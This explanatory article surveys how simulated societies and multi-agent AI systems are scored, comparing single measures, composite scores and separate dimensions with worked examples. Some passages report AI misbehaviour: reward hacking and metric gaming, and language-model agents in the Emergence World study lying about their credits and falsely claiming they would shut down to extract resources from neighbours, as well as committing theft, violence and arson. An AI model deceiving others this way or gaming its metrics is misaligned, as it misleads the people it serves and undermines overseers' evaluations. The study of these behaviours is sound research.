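# Single scores and separate dimensions in the evaluation of simulated societies and multi-agent systems

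## What it means to score a simulated society

A simulated society is a computer program in which many agents act in a shared environment and affect one another. An agent is any unit of the program that takes in information and chooses actions, and it may represent a trader, a fisherman or a voter. Social scientists build these programs to find out how individual choices add up to collective patterns. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) defines social simulation in roughly this way. Computer scientists also build them to see how AI systems behave around each other. After a run, an evaluator may score the society with one number or several. This choice affects what a reader can learn from the run and, in some cases, how the agents behave in the next one.

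### Agents and groups

The agents come in three main kinds. Rule-based agents follow instructions a programmer wrote in advance. In the yard-sale model, for example, agents meet in random pairs and make a fair exchange whose stake depends on the poorer agent's wealth. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, a number the program assigns after each action. Language-model agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model takes in a written account of the situation and produces the agent's next words or action as text.

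*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for language-model agents that is simple enough to follow by hand. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, the catches become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. If the lake starts full, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely.

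It is debatable whether five simulated fishermen count as a society. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained interaction. They argue that no existing system of AI agents meets all four. But the word is commonly used more loosely, and even small groups are difficult to score.

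The natural score for a single agent is its return, the total reward it collects over the run. When several agents with different interests share an environment, one agent's return can be misleading about how the group is doing. Suppose that four agents in the GovSim lake take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 30. The fifth has the best month of anyone, but the lake drops from 100 tons to 30 and recovers only to 60. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) also found that one agent's return was a poor indicator of what the group was doing. In their commons game, learning agents gather apples that stop regrowing if the agents strip an area bare.

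Adding up every agent's reward partly fixes this, because the total eventually falls if the lake empties. But a total doesn't show how rewards are divided among the agents. In the yard-sale model, total wealth is fixed and every exchange is fair, yet repeated trading drives wealth towards extreme concentration. Checking each agent separately would not catch this either. As Lee and colleagues point out, agents can each pursue their own objective competently and together produce an inefficient, biased or unstable result.

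In team games, a large class of multi-agent systems, all agents receive the same reward, so the team's reward or win rate is the obvious score. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found that every team-game method it reviewed used one or the other. In mixed-motive games, each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly conflict. Researchers who study these games agree that the summed return of all agents matters, and most also measure how well the agents cooperated. The review found little consensus on how to measure cooperation, and many of the measures were subjective or specific to one task.

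### The vocabulary

An *outcome metric* is a number, computed from a run, that describes how the whole system fared. A *dimension* is one separately measured aspect of the outcome, such as output, equality or survival. A society's *profile* is the list of its values on all dimensions, without combining them. In GovSim, for example, the average profile of societies of GPT-4o agents over fifteen runs was 9.3 months of resource survival out of 12, 55.0 per cent efficiency, 94.4 per cent equality and 10.8 per cent over-usage (the share of actions that took more than the resource could replace). A *composite score* is one number computed from several dimensions using a formula called the *aggregation rule*.

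An outcome metric describes a society as a whole, which is sometimes too coarse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which extends GovSim to societies with one dominant agent, measures over-usage separately for the dominant agent and its subordinates, because the total does not show who took too much.

A score may also measure a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the goal but can differ from it. Researchers who work with Clean-up, a game in which apples grow only while the agents keep a nearby river reasonably free of pollution, often use the amount of waste the agents clear as a proxy for cooperation. Li and Tao describe a less reliable proxy in simulations of human behaviour with language models, where researchers take believable transcripts as evidence that the simulation is realistic. They argue that an agent can write a speech that convincingly sounds like a voter's and still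 make decisions that no voter would.

*Gaming* a measure means raising it in ways that do not serve the goal. When a trained AI system does this, it is usually called reward hacking. If Clean-up agents were rewarded on the waste count alone, they would have every reason to keep scrubbing a river that was already clean enough, which would give them an excellent count but leave the apples unpicked.

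### The Gini coefficient

Equality needs a formula, and nearly everyone in this field takes it from economics. The Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912, runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one member has everything. For n agents with amounts x₁ to xₙ it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n × total of all x)

The Gini coefficient, G, adds up the differences in resources between every pair of agents, then scales the sum by the number of agents and their total resources. Simulation researchers usually report equality as 1 − G, so that a higher score is better.

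If four agents catch 12, 24, 36 and 48 tons of fish, the total is 120 tons. The six pairs of agents differ by 12, 24, 36, 12, 24 and 12 tons, which also adds up to 120. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each direction, so the numerator is 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 120 = 960. The Gini coefficient is 240/960 = 0.25, and equality is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now change the catches but keep the total at 120:

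| Catches of the four agents | Total | Gini | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 24, 36, 48 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20, 20, 20, 60 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0, 40, 40, 40 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the first row the catches rise in steps, in the second one agent is rich, and in the third one agent gets nothing. All three rows have the same total and the same equality score. Dividing every catch by ten also leaves the coefficient unchanged, so a society in which everyone has equally little scores a perfect 1 on equality.

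The highest possible Gini coefficient also depends on group size. When one agent takes everything, the coefficient is 0.75 in a group of four and 0.90 in a group of ten, so equality figures from groups of different sizes are not quite on the same scale. Measured equality can rise because an agent dies. If the agent with nothing in the last row starves and the researcher computes the coefficient over survivors only, the catches are now 40, 40 and 40, and equality rises from 0.75 to 1. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) computes the coefficient over survivors, in populations of at most ten language-model agents. It warns that a change in one agent's wealth can shift the figure materially and that readers should take it as a rough indication.

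The formula can also fail when rewards are negative. In the Coin Game, another standard test, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is the other agent's colour. When both agents pick up every coin they can, their expected reward is zero, so the formula divides by zero or a number close to it.

### One measure, a composite score, or separate measures

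A researcher can report on a run in three ways. The first is to use a single measure, such as total output or a team's win rate. The second is to measure several dimensions and combine them into a composite score. The third is to measure several dimensions but report them separately, as a profile.

Composite scores are often used to compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, is a manual for building them. The steps require a good deal of judgement and include choosing the variables, filling in missing data, putting everything on a common scale, weighting, aggregating, and testing how far the result depends on those decisions. According to a later OECD publication, a composite is much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators, but users easily and often misread composites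 because they cannot see what went into them.

In research on simulated commons, reporting dimensions separately is the older practice. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately track a system whose agents have mixed incentives, and defined four metrics: efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the run agents collect their rewards, on average) and peace (how rarely agents knock one another out of the game). Piatti and colleagues adopted both the argument and the practice for GovSim. Researchers still have to judge which dimensions to measure, and each measure may itself compress a lot of information, as the Gini coefficient does.

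The phrase "multiple metrics" can mean either a composite score or a set of separate measures, which causes a lot of confusion. Suppose an experiment finds that agents do better when their reward blends output and equality than when it is output alone. That experiment compares a composite score with a single measure. It doesn't test whether keeping output and equality separate would work better still, because no group in the experiment did so. The number of metrics can also differ between training and reporting. Perolat and colleagues trained each agent on one reward, the apples it collected, but described the group with four separate metrics, so the count for that study depends on whether it refers to training or reporting.

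### Describing, ranking and steering

The same formula can be used for different purposes. The least consequential is description, where a metric records what happened in a run and nothing afterwards depends on it. The four metrics in the commons game were used this way. No agent received a reward for equality or peace, and the researchers used the metrics to track how the group changed during training.

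A profile of separate scores can rank systems only when the dimensions agree. In GovSim's main comparison, which used models that are now old, GPT-4o came first on every dimension, so it ranked first without any rule for weighting them. Second place depends on the dimension. Claude 3 Opus sustained the resource slightly longer than GPT-4-turbo (6.9 months against 6.6) and reached the full twelve months in more runs, while GPT-4-turbo had larger gains, higher equality and lower over-usage. The uncertainty around most of these figures is wider than the gap between the two models, but even with perfect data the order would depend on how much weight survival gets relative to the rest. This problem can disappear with newer models. In the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 reached the maximum on survival, gain, efficiency and equality, with no over-usage.

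A metric is a target when someone or something acts to raise it. The plainest case is training an agent on the metric, and another is prompting a language model to maximise it. Selecting methods by their scores also makes the metric a target. A researcher who tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the highest equality has selected for equality, even though no agent had access to the figure. The *optimisation pressure* on a metric is how strongly training, prompting or selection pushes it up. In a team game, the shared reward is used to train the agents, rank the methods and describe the result.

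These uses carry different risks. A metric can mislead even when nobody responds to it, but gaming requires someone to act on it. In GovSim, societies of Llama-3-70B agents scored 90.7 per cent on equality, yet they destroyed their shared resource within the first month of every run. The equality figure alone would have given readers a badly mistaken picture, but nobody had gamed it. Piatti and colleagues tested existing models and offered no reward for equality, and the agents simply took fairly equal shares as they exhausted the resource. If someone had trained agents to raise that figure, the agents could have done so by exhausting the resource quickly and evenly. The misleading number would then have become a Goodhart failure, in which a proxy stops tracking the goal because someone is optimising it.

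### Three invented societies

Three hypothetical societies each have scores from 0 to 1 for output, equality, and survival. Output is the amount produced per month while the society lasts, as a share of the highest rate the simulation allows. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Survival is the share of the planned run that the society completes before it collapses.

| Society | Output | Equality | Survival |
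|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Output here is a monthly rate, which keeps it separate from survival. A total over the whole planned run would also depend on how long the society survived, as GovSim's efficiency measure does. In GovSim, five agents who empty the lake in the first month catch 100 tons out of a possible 600 and score 16.7 per cent, however productive that month was.

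Society A is rich and lasts for most of the run, but a few members hold most of what it produces. Society C produces almost as much as possible and shares it almost evenly, but lasts only a tenth of the planned time. Society B is middling in output, equality and duration.

Which of the three did best depends on the measure. C scores highest on output and equality, and A scores highest on survival. C is of no use to a designer who needs a system to run for years, but someone planning a short relief operation might consider it. B doesn't come first on any measure, but it is the only one without a very low score somewhere.

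## What one number leaves out

The three invented societies differ by design. Real simulations can differ just as sharply, and the commons game of Perolat and colleagues is simple enough to show why.

### The commons game

The game takes place on a grid where apples grow at fixed spots. Each agent sees only the part of the map ahead of it and earns one point for every apple it collects. An episode, one full play of the game, lasts 1,000 time steps. The map then resets, but the agents keep what they have learned.

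An apple can grow back after an agent picks it. The chance of this on each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of the spot:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 10 steps |

A spot with five apples around it recovers ten times faster than a spot with two. The group therefore does best when everyone leaves some apples unpicked, but the next agent can take any apple that one agent leaves.

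Agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the target can't collect apples while it is out, and the shooter loses a little time chasing and aiming.

### The four formulas

For N agents and an episode of T steps, the metrics are:

- Efficiency = (total rewards of all agents) / T
- Equality = 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns
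- Sustainability = the average of t₁ to t_N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects an apple
- Peace = (N × T − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per time step. Peace is the average number of agents in play. If twelve agents play for 1,000 steps and hit one another 120 times, and each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, they lose 120 × 25 = 3,000 of their 12,000 agent-steps. Peace is then 9,000 / 1,000 = 9.

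Sustainability is harder to interpret. Agents that collect apples at a steady pace for the whole episode score about 500. If they keep the same pace but run out of apples halfway through, they score about 250. But an agent that collects only one apple in the whole episode, at step 900, scores 900. A high sustainability score indicates a good outcome only if efficiency is also reasonably high.

### Recovery through conflict

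Perolat and colleagues followed these metrics over thousands of training episodes and found three phases.

In the first 900 or so episodes, which the researchers called *naïvety*, the agents begin by wandering at random and picking up apples when they run into them. Apples stay plentiful, and efficiency is close to its highest level. The agents slowly learn to head for dense patches. They also learn that the beam brings them no benefit and stop using it, so peace rises.

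*Tragedy* runs from about episode 900 to about episode 1,500. Each agent has become so good at harvesting that the apples have no time to grow back. At the worst point, the apples run out about halfway through the episode, and the agents together collect less than half as many as they did when they moved at random.

In the last phase, *maturity*, the agents learn to use the beam to keep rivals away from scarce apples. They later use it even when apples are less scarce, and peace falls steadily. Meanwhile, efficiency and sustainability rise until both slightly exceed their levels before the tragedy. Agents in time-out can't harvest, so fewer agents are harvesting at any moment and the stock survives to the end of the episode.

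The efficiency curve starts high, collapses and then fully recovers. The agents had learned to knock each other out of the game with the beam, but a reader who saw only the curve would naturally attribute the recovery to restraint. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and those agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. This supports the view that the beam, rather than restraint, protected the stock.

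Adding sustainability to the report would not have corrected the mistake, because sustainability recovers along with efficiency. The conflict shows up in the peace metric. An extra metric is useful only if it can move differently from those already reported, so the choice of metrics matters more than the number.

Whether the fall in peace is bad depends on what the beam represents. If it represents violence, the mature society is a violent one, but it could also represent the defence of property. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while most of the others exhausted the rest of the map. Peace measures how much playing time the agents lose to the beam, whichever of these it represents.

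The equality score is also incomplete, because its formula uses returns from one episode at a time and gives the same value whether one agent wins every episode or the agents take turns. On maps with walled areas, where an agent could easily guard the only entrance, the first agent to learn this took most of the rewards. The others caught up on one such map, but the same agent stayed ahead on another, where some areas were richer than others.

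The recovery may also depend on how the agents learn. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the recovery with the learning algorithm that Perolat and colleagues used. But with PPO, which is more widely used today, the agents stayed in the tragedy phase however long they trained.

### The same claim in later work

Perolat and colleagues claimed that no single number can adequately track such a system. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) repeated this almost word for word in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) argued similarly in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, warning that a single number can hide problems such as high inequality. Repeating the claim does not make it better supported, but both papers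 also contain useful examples.

Hughes and colleagues studied Harvest, a close relative of the commons game in which the beam imposes a fine. The target loses 50 points and the shooter loses 1, so each fine lowers the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples. They gave some agents a dislike of earning less than others. These agents fined the ones that over-harvested, and the apples lasted much longer. But the fines kept the group's total reward well below the number of apples it ate.

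Conflict directly lowers the total reward in Harvest but not in the commons game, because a designer chose to attach points to the beam in Harvest. Harvest's total reward is the number of apples minus 51 times the number of fines, so it is a composite of consumption and conflict, even though it looks like a single measure.

Wei and colleagues compared two ways of training pairs of agents in Clean-up, the river-cleaning game. The pairs did almost the same amount of cleaning in total, 0.30 against 0.28 on the paper's scale. On a measure of how evenly they shared the work, where 1 is an even split and 0 means that one agent does everything, the first method scored 0.74 and the second scored 0. Total labour was a separate dimension in this study, but it still did not show that one agent did all the cleaning under the second method.

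The papers report different metrics. Hughes and colleagues dropped peace and, for Clean-up, added the amount of waste the agents cleared. Wei and colleagues dropped sustainability and peace, and added two measures of labour. They also replaced N with N − 1 in the denominator of the Gini formula, so that equality is 0 when one agent has everything, whatever the size of the group.

### Emergence World

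Akkil and colleagues used separate measures in a much richer simulation. They ran five copies of a virtual town for 15 days, with ten language-model agents in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled all ten agents in one world, Gemini 3 Flash in another, Grok 4.1 Fast in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth world, Mixed, used all four models. The agents had the same roles, rules and starting resources in every world.

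An agent dies if its energy reaches zero, and recharging costs credits. Agents earn credits by pitching their achievements to their neighbours, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also request or steal credits from other agents. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three. Agents can pass new laws if 70 per cent of them agree.

Akkil and colleagues defined eleven indicators, covering survival, crime, voting, exploration of the town, use of tools, public writing, relationships, the economy, growth of the constitution, deception and the creation of new tools. The table gives results for most of them. For crime, it uses the paper's own label for the level of violence.

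| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence | None | Extreme | Medium | Extreme | Low |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Buildings visited by at least 3 agents | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
| Tools used by at least 3 agents | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
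| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient of credits | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Credits transferred per agent per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 | Undefined | Undefined |

Fortune (2026) described the Claude world as a "largely stable democratic society with zero crime". The crime count supports this, and all ten agents survived. But the Claude world also had the most verified deceptions. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the town's records showed that it still had credits.

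The GPT-5-mini world had few crimes and no verified deceptions, so it ranks at or near the top on both safety indicators. But all ten of its agents died. They cast no votes and took few actions of any kind, including breaking rules. The Gemini world had the most crime, but all ten of its agents survived. The Mixed world lost seven of its ten agents but still ranked first on exploration, tool use, public writing and credit transfers.

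Some of these rankings are less reliable than they look, because the crime indicator is a running total that stops growing when a population dies out. About 4.6 per cent of actions in the Grok world were violations, close to the 5.3 per cent in the Gemini world, but the Grok agents were all dead within four days, which kept their total low.

The reported counts also vary. IFLScience quoted a launch figure of 352 crimes in the Mixed world, while the paper counts 237. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of those 237, so the total is a poor measure of how the other eight agents behaved. The paper also gives two figures for one of these Gemini agents' acts of arson, 28 in one passage and 56 in another.

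The deception ranking requires even more care. A language model screened all 70,489 actions in the five worlds, and Akkil and colleagues then checked the actions it flagged against records of credits, votes and actions. In the Claude world it flagged 29 actions, of which 18 were lies about credits and 11 belonged to declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. The researchers left the experiments out of the total and counted a lie once for each agent who heard it. All 29 flags came from about six episodes.

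Nine further possible deceptions in the Mixed world could be neither confirmed nor ruled out. If all nine were real, that world would have 21, more than the Claude agents' 18. The Grok agents managed four in about four days, nearly the same daily rate as the Claude agents' 18 in 15 days. These counts are fairly good evidence that a society with no recorded crime can contain a good deal of dishonesty, but much weaker evidence that the Claude agents were the most dishonest.

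Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times but published figures from one representative run. They report that each world's broad outcome was the same every time, though the exact numbers varied. The gap between complete survival and extinction is therefore worth taking seriously, unlike the gap between Gini coefficients of 0.48 and 0.51. They chose cheaper models over each company's flagship because 15 days of continuous running is expensive, and they don't claim to rank the models. All the researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has an interest in showing that short, simple tests miss important things.

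### One indicator or all eleven

Akkil and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a scorecard with many dimensions, because a ranking on any single indicator would hide where each world did well or badly. Their results support the case against single indicators, because a ranking on crime alone would miss the deaths in the GPT-5-mini world, and one on survival alone would miss the crime in the Gemini world.

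But the results do not show that separate scores are better than a composite of all eleven, because the study never calculated a composite. A composite could deduct points from the Claude world for deception and from the GPT-5-mini world for its deaths. Both problems would then affect the score, though a strong result elsewhere might outweigh either one, depending on the formula. The commons game does not settle the question either. Efficiency alone hides the conflict, but a score that deducted points for each use of the beam would reflect it.

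Neither study tests whether separate measures make gaming less likely. The commons agents were rewarded only for their own apples, and in Emergence World nobody trained, selected or instructed the agents to raise the eleven indicators. However, the Emergence World instructions encouraged some of the behaviour the indicators count. Agents were urged to explore the town and told they could gain "Influence", one of their basic needs, by publishing blog posts or getting proposals accepted. The instructions also listed punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, with a warning that physical violence was criminal. The figures therefore partly reflect how the models responded to these instructions, but they show how much information a single indicator can lose when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

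### Measures with no value

The results for Emergence World include no Gini coefficient for the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds. Neither world had survivors, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Akkil and colleagues left the two extinct worlds out of their comparison of equality. That is honest, but an average over the surviving worlds would leave out the two worst outcomes without any sign of it. The alternatives aren't obviously better. An equality score of 1 would treat an extinct society as perfectly fair, while a score of 0 would imply that one agent owned everything. Using the last value before extinction would compare a society about to die out with others at the end of a full run.

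Partial extinction causes a less visible problem. The Mixed world's coefficient of 0.59 covers only its three survivors. That is close to the maximum of 0.67 for three agents, while Claude's 0.48 is well below the maximum of 0.90 for ten. If the researchers had counted the seven dead agents as owning nothing, the Mixed world's coefficient would have been

1 − (3/10) × (1 − 0.59) = 0.88

The Mixed world is the most unequal of the three by either method, but the gap between it and the others is far larger when the calculation includes the dead.

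Other measures can fail in the same way. The share of votes in favour has no value in the GPT-5-mini world, where nobody voted. In the commons game, sustainability has no value for an agent that never collects an apple, because there is no collection time to average. An evaluator can leave such a gap in a profile and explain it, but must fill the gap or leave something out to calculate a composite score. The societies with gaps are often the ones that did worst.

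### Who decides what is healthy

A figure such as 98 per cent approval isn't good or bad in itself, so Akkil and colleagues suggested healthy ranges for some of the indicators. The table compares those ranges with the results for the three worlds that had survivors. "Relationships declared" is the share of possible links between agents that were declared. "Variety" is the share of the 20 available relationship types in use, and "evenness" is higher when no single type dominates.

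| | Healthy range | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 55–85% | 98% | Within range | Close to 55% |
| Relationships declared | Above 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Variety of relationships | Above 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Evenness of relationships | Above 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Gini coefficient | Below 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Credits transferred per agent per day | Above 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 |

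The Claude world falls outside all six healthy ranges. The Gemini world is inside three, and the Mixed world is inside at least three. Ranking the worlds by their number of healthy results would put the Claude world, which had no recorded crime and no deaths, below the Gemini world, which had the most crime, and the Mixed world, which lost seven of its ten agents. Akkil and colleagues do not add up the results this way, and they describe the Claude world as stable. The ranges are their own judgements, and a different set could easily reverse the order.

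The voting range has a further problem because the approval rate may leave out some disagreement. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping, and Gizmodo interpreted the Claude figure the same way. But a proposal passes automatically once seven of the ten agents support it, and the proposer counts as one of the seven. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7, close to the six further votes that a proposal needs. Voting probably often ended before the remaining agents had taken part, so the approval rate would not show any disagreement among them.

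The researchers also gave each world a short label, the most compressed kind of summary in the paper. They labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", a category they define as applying only to worlds whose population is intact. But that world met their definition of collapse, which is fewer than half of the original agents still operating before the 15 days are over. So did the Mixed world, which ended with three agents.

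## How several dimensions are combined into one score

Researchers turn a profile into a composite score in three steps. *Normalising* puts every dimension on a common scale, *weighting* sets how much each dimension counts, and *aggregating* combines the results with a formula. A different choice at any step can change which society ranks first. For societies A, B and C from the opening section, reasonable choices can put any of the three first.

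### Normalising

GovSim measures survival in months, gains in tons and over-usage as a percentage. Adding 9 months to 66 tons gives 75 of nothing in particular. The usual solution is to pick a lowest and a highest value for each dimension and work out how far along that range a society falls:

Normalised value = (raw value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A society that lasts 9 months on a range from 0 to 12 months gets 9/12 = 0.75. When lower is better, as with over-usage, the researcher subtracts the result from 1 so that a higher number is always better.

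The rules of the simulation can set the ends of the range, as with the 12-month limit. Total wealth or the number of public posts may have no natural maximum, so researchers must choose one or use the best result they have seen. The values for A, B and C are already normalised, on ranges that run from the worst possible result to the best. Voting and other rank-based methods don't need normalised values because they use only the order of the societies on each dimension.

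### Weighting

The simplest composite is the weighted arithmetic mean. If x₁ to xₖ are the normalised values and w₁ to wₖ are weights that add up to 1, then

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The table scores the three societies with three sets of weights.

| Weights (output, equality, survival) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.7575 | C |
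| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.57 | B |

Each of these weightings produces a different winner, and none is absurd. If equality and survival split the remaining weight equally, C scores higher than A once the weight on output exceeds about 0.45.

A weight in an arithmetic mean works more like an exchange rate between dimensions than a measure of importance, which is how people often think of it. With weights of 0.50 on output and 0.25 on survival, a society that loses 0.2 on survival can make up for it by gaining 0.1 on output. Equal weights set the rate at one for one. It is usually easier to say how much survival a society should be willing to give up for more output than to say how important survival is in the abstract.

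### Why the range acts like a weight

In an arithmetic mean, each extra raw unit on a dimension adds w / (highest value − lowest value) to the score, where w is the dimension's weight. Halving a dimension's range therefore has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its weight relative to the others, so one dimension can dominate even when the reported weights are equal.

Suppose someone normalises the three societies' scores again, using the lowest and highest scores among them on each dimension. The range is now 0.65 to 0.99 for output, 0.30 to 0.95 for equality, and 0.10 to 0.90 for survival.

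| Society | Output | Equality | Survival | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| B | 0 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

C ranks first, although the weights are equal and the societies haven't changed. Output has the narrowest range, so this method stretches differences in output the most. Keeping the original ranges and using weights of about 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22 would give the same ranking. Those weights are close to the ones that put C first in the earlier table.

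When ranges are taken from the data, adding a society can also change how the others rank. If a fourth society scores 0 on everything, the three ranges now start at 0. A's mean becomes 0.74 and C's becomes 0.70, so A overtakes C even though their raw scores haven't changed. Fixed ranges prevent this, though someone still has to choose them.

### Aggregating

The arithmetic mean is one of several possible aggregation rules. The main alternatives are:

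- Weighted geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ
- Minimum: the smallest of x₁ to xₖ
- Mean with floors: the arithmetic mean if every dimension reaches its floor, and 0 otherwise

The rules differ mainly in compensation, the extent to which a high value on one dimension can make up for a low value on another. All the means in this table use equal weights.

| Rule | Compensation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
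| Arithmetic mean | Full, at a fixed rate | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean | Partial, and harder as a value nears 0 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | None | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Mean with floors of 0.20 | Full above the floors, none below | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Mean with floors of 0.40 | Full above the floors, none below | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

C ranks above B under the arithmetic mean, because its high output and equality make up for most of its very low survival, but it ranks last under the geometric mean. With equal weights, a society whose survival halves must double its score on another dimension to keep the same geometric mean. C has almost no room to do that, because its output and equality are already close to 1. It would have to raise its survival from 0.10 to 0.29 to match B.

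Under a geometric mean, the rate of exchange between dimensions also depends on a society's current scores on them. For C, a small gain in survival adds about ten times as much to the combined score as an equal gain in output, because C's output is about ten times its survival. For B, the two gains add equally to the combined score.

A zero on any dimension makes the geometric mean zero. That may be right for a society that died out, but it means two societies that each have a zero somewhere get the same score, however different they are otherwise.

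Some researchers multiply the dimensions together without taking the root. With equal weights, this gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. The products are 0.243 for A, 0.275 for B and 0.094 for C.

Normalisation affects the geometric mean differently. If the range starts at zero, raising its upper end divides every society's result by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. But moving the lower end can change a society's result a great deal. In a 12-month run, C lasts 1.2 months. If the range for survival starts at one month instead of zero, C's survival score falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and its geometric mean falls from 0.45 to 0.26.

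The minimum rules out compensation altogether, but it ignores every value except the lowest. A society with 0.10 on all three dimensions would tie with C. Floors are less drastic, but the result depends on where the researcher sets them. A ranks first with floors of 0.20, and B ranks first with floors of 0.40. With floors, a tiny change in one measurement can also take a society from a good score to zero, which is a problem in simulations because results often vary a lot between runs.

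The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, the *power means*. A power mean is calculated by raising every value to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. A power of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, powers close to 0 approach the geometric mean, and very large negative powers approach the minimum. With equal weights, A scores higher than B until p falls to about 0.32. By choosing p, a researcher can set how far high values compensate for low ones, anywhere between the arithmetic mean and the minimum, but has to justify the choice.

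### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott et al., 2021) used composite scores as training targets. In its main simulation, four or ten reinforcement-learning agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, earning between 10 and 30 coins per house depending on their skill. Another learning system, the *planner*, sets income-tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with its money and falls with its labour, while the planner learns to maximise a score for the whole society.

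The researchers trained planners on two different scores. One is

Equality × productivity

The planner's score is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins the agents hold. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it is 0 when one agent has everything. Raising equality therefore improves the score only if productivity falls by a smaller proportion. A tax that raises equality from 0.50 to 0.60 improves the score as long as productivity falls by less than a sixth. If equality is already 0.90, a tax that raises it to 1.00 improves the score only if productivity falls by less than a tenth.

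The other score, the *utilitarian* objective, is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The weights are inversely proportional to each agent's money, so poorer agents count for more. This weighting favors equality without measuring it separately. The score also reflects how hard the agents work, which the product does not.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three other tax systems: no tax, a schedule adapted from the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where each agent makes a single decision, the Saez formula is optimal, and the planner learned nearly the same tax. In the richer simulation, with four agents on the main map, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 8 per cent on the utilitarian objective and by over 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent.

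The Saez tax did worse partly because its formula treats the agents' incomes as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy fewer materials, which lowered the incomes of the gatherers who sold them.

The ranking of the other tax systems depended on the score. The Saez tax always beat the US-style tax on the utilitarian objective, but the US-style tax often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. Having no tax always produced the highest productivity and the lowest equality.

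The choice of score also affected the taxes the planner learned. With four agents, the taxes were similar under both scores, but with ten they differed, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity.

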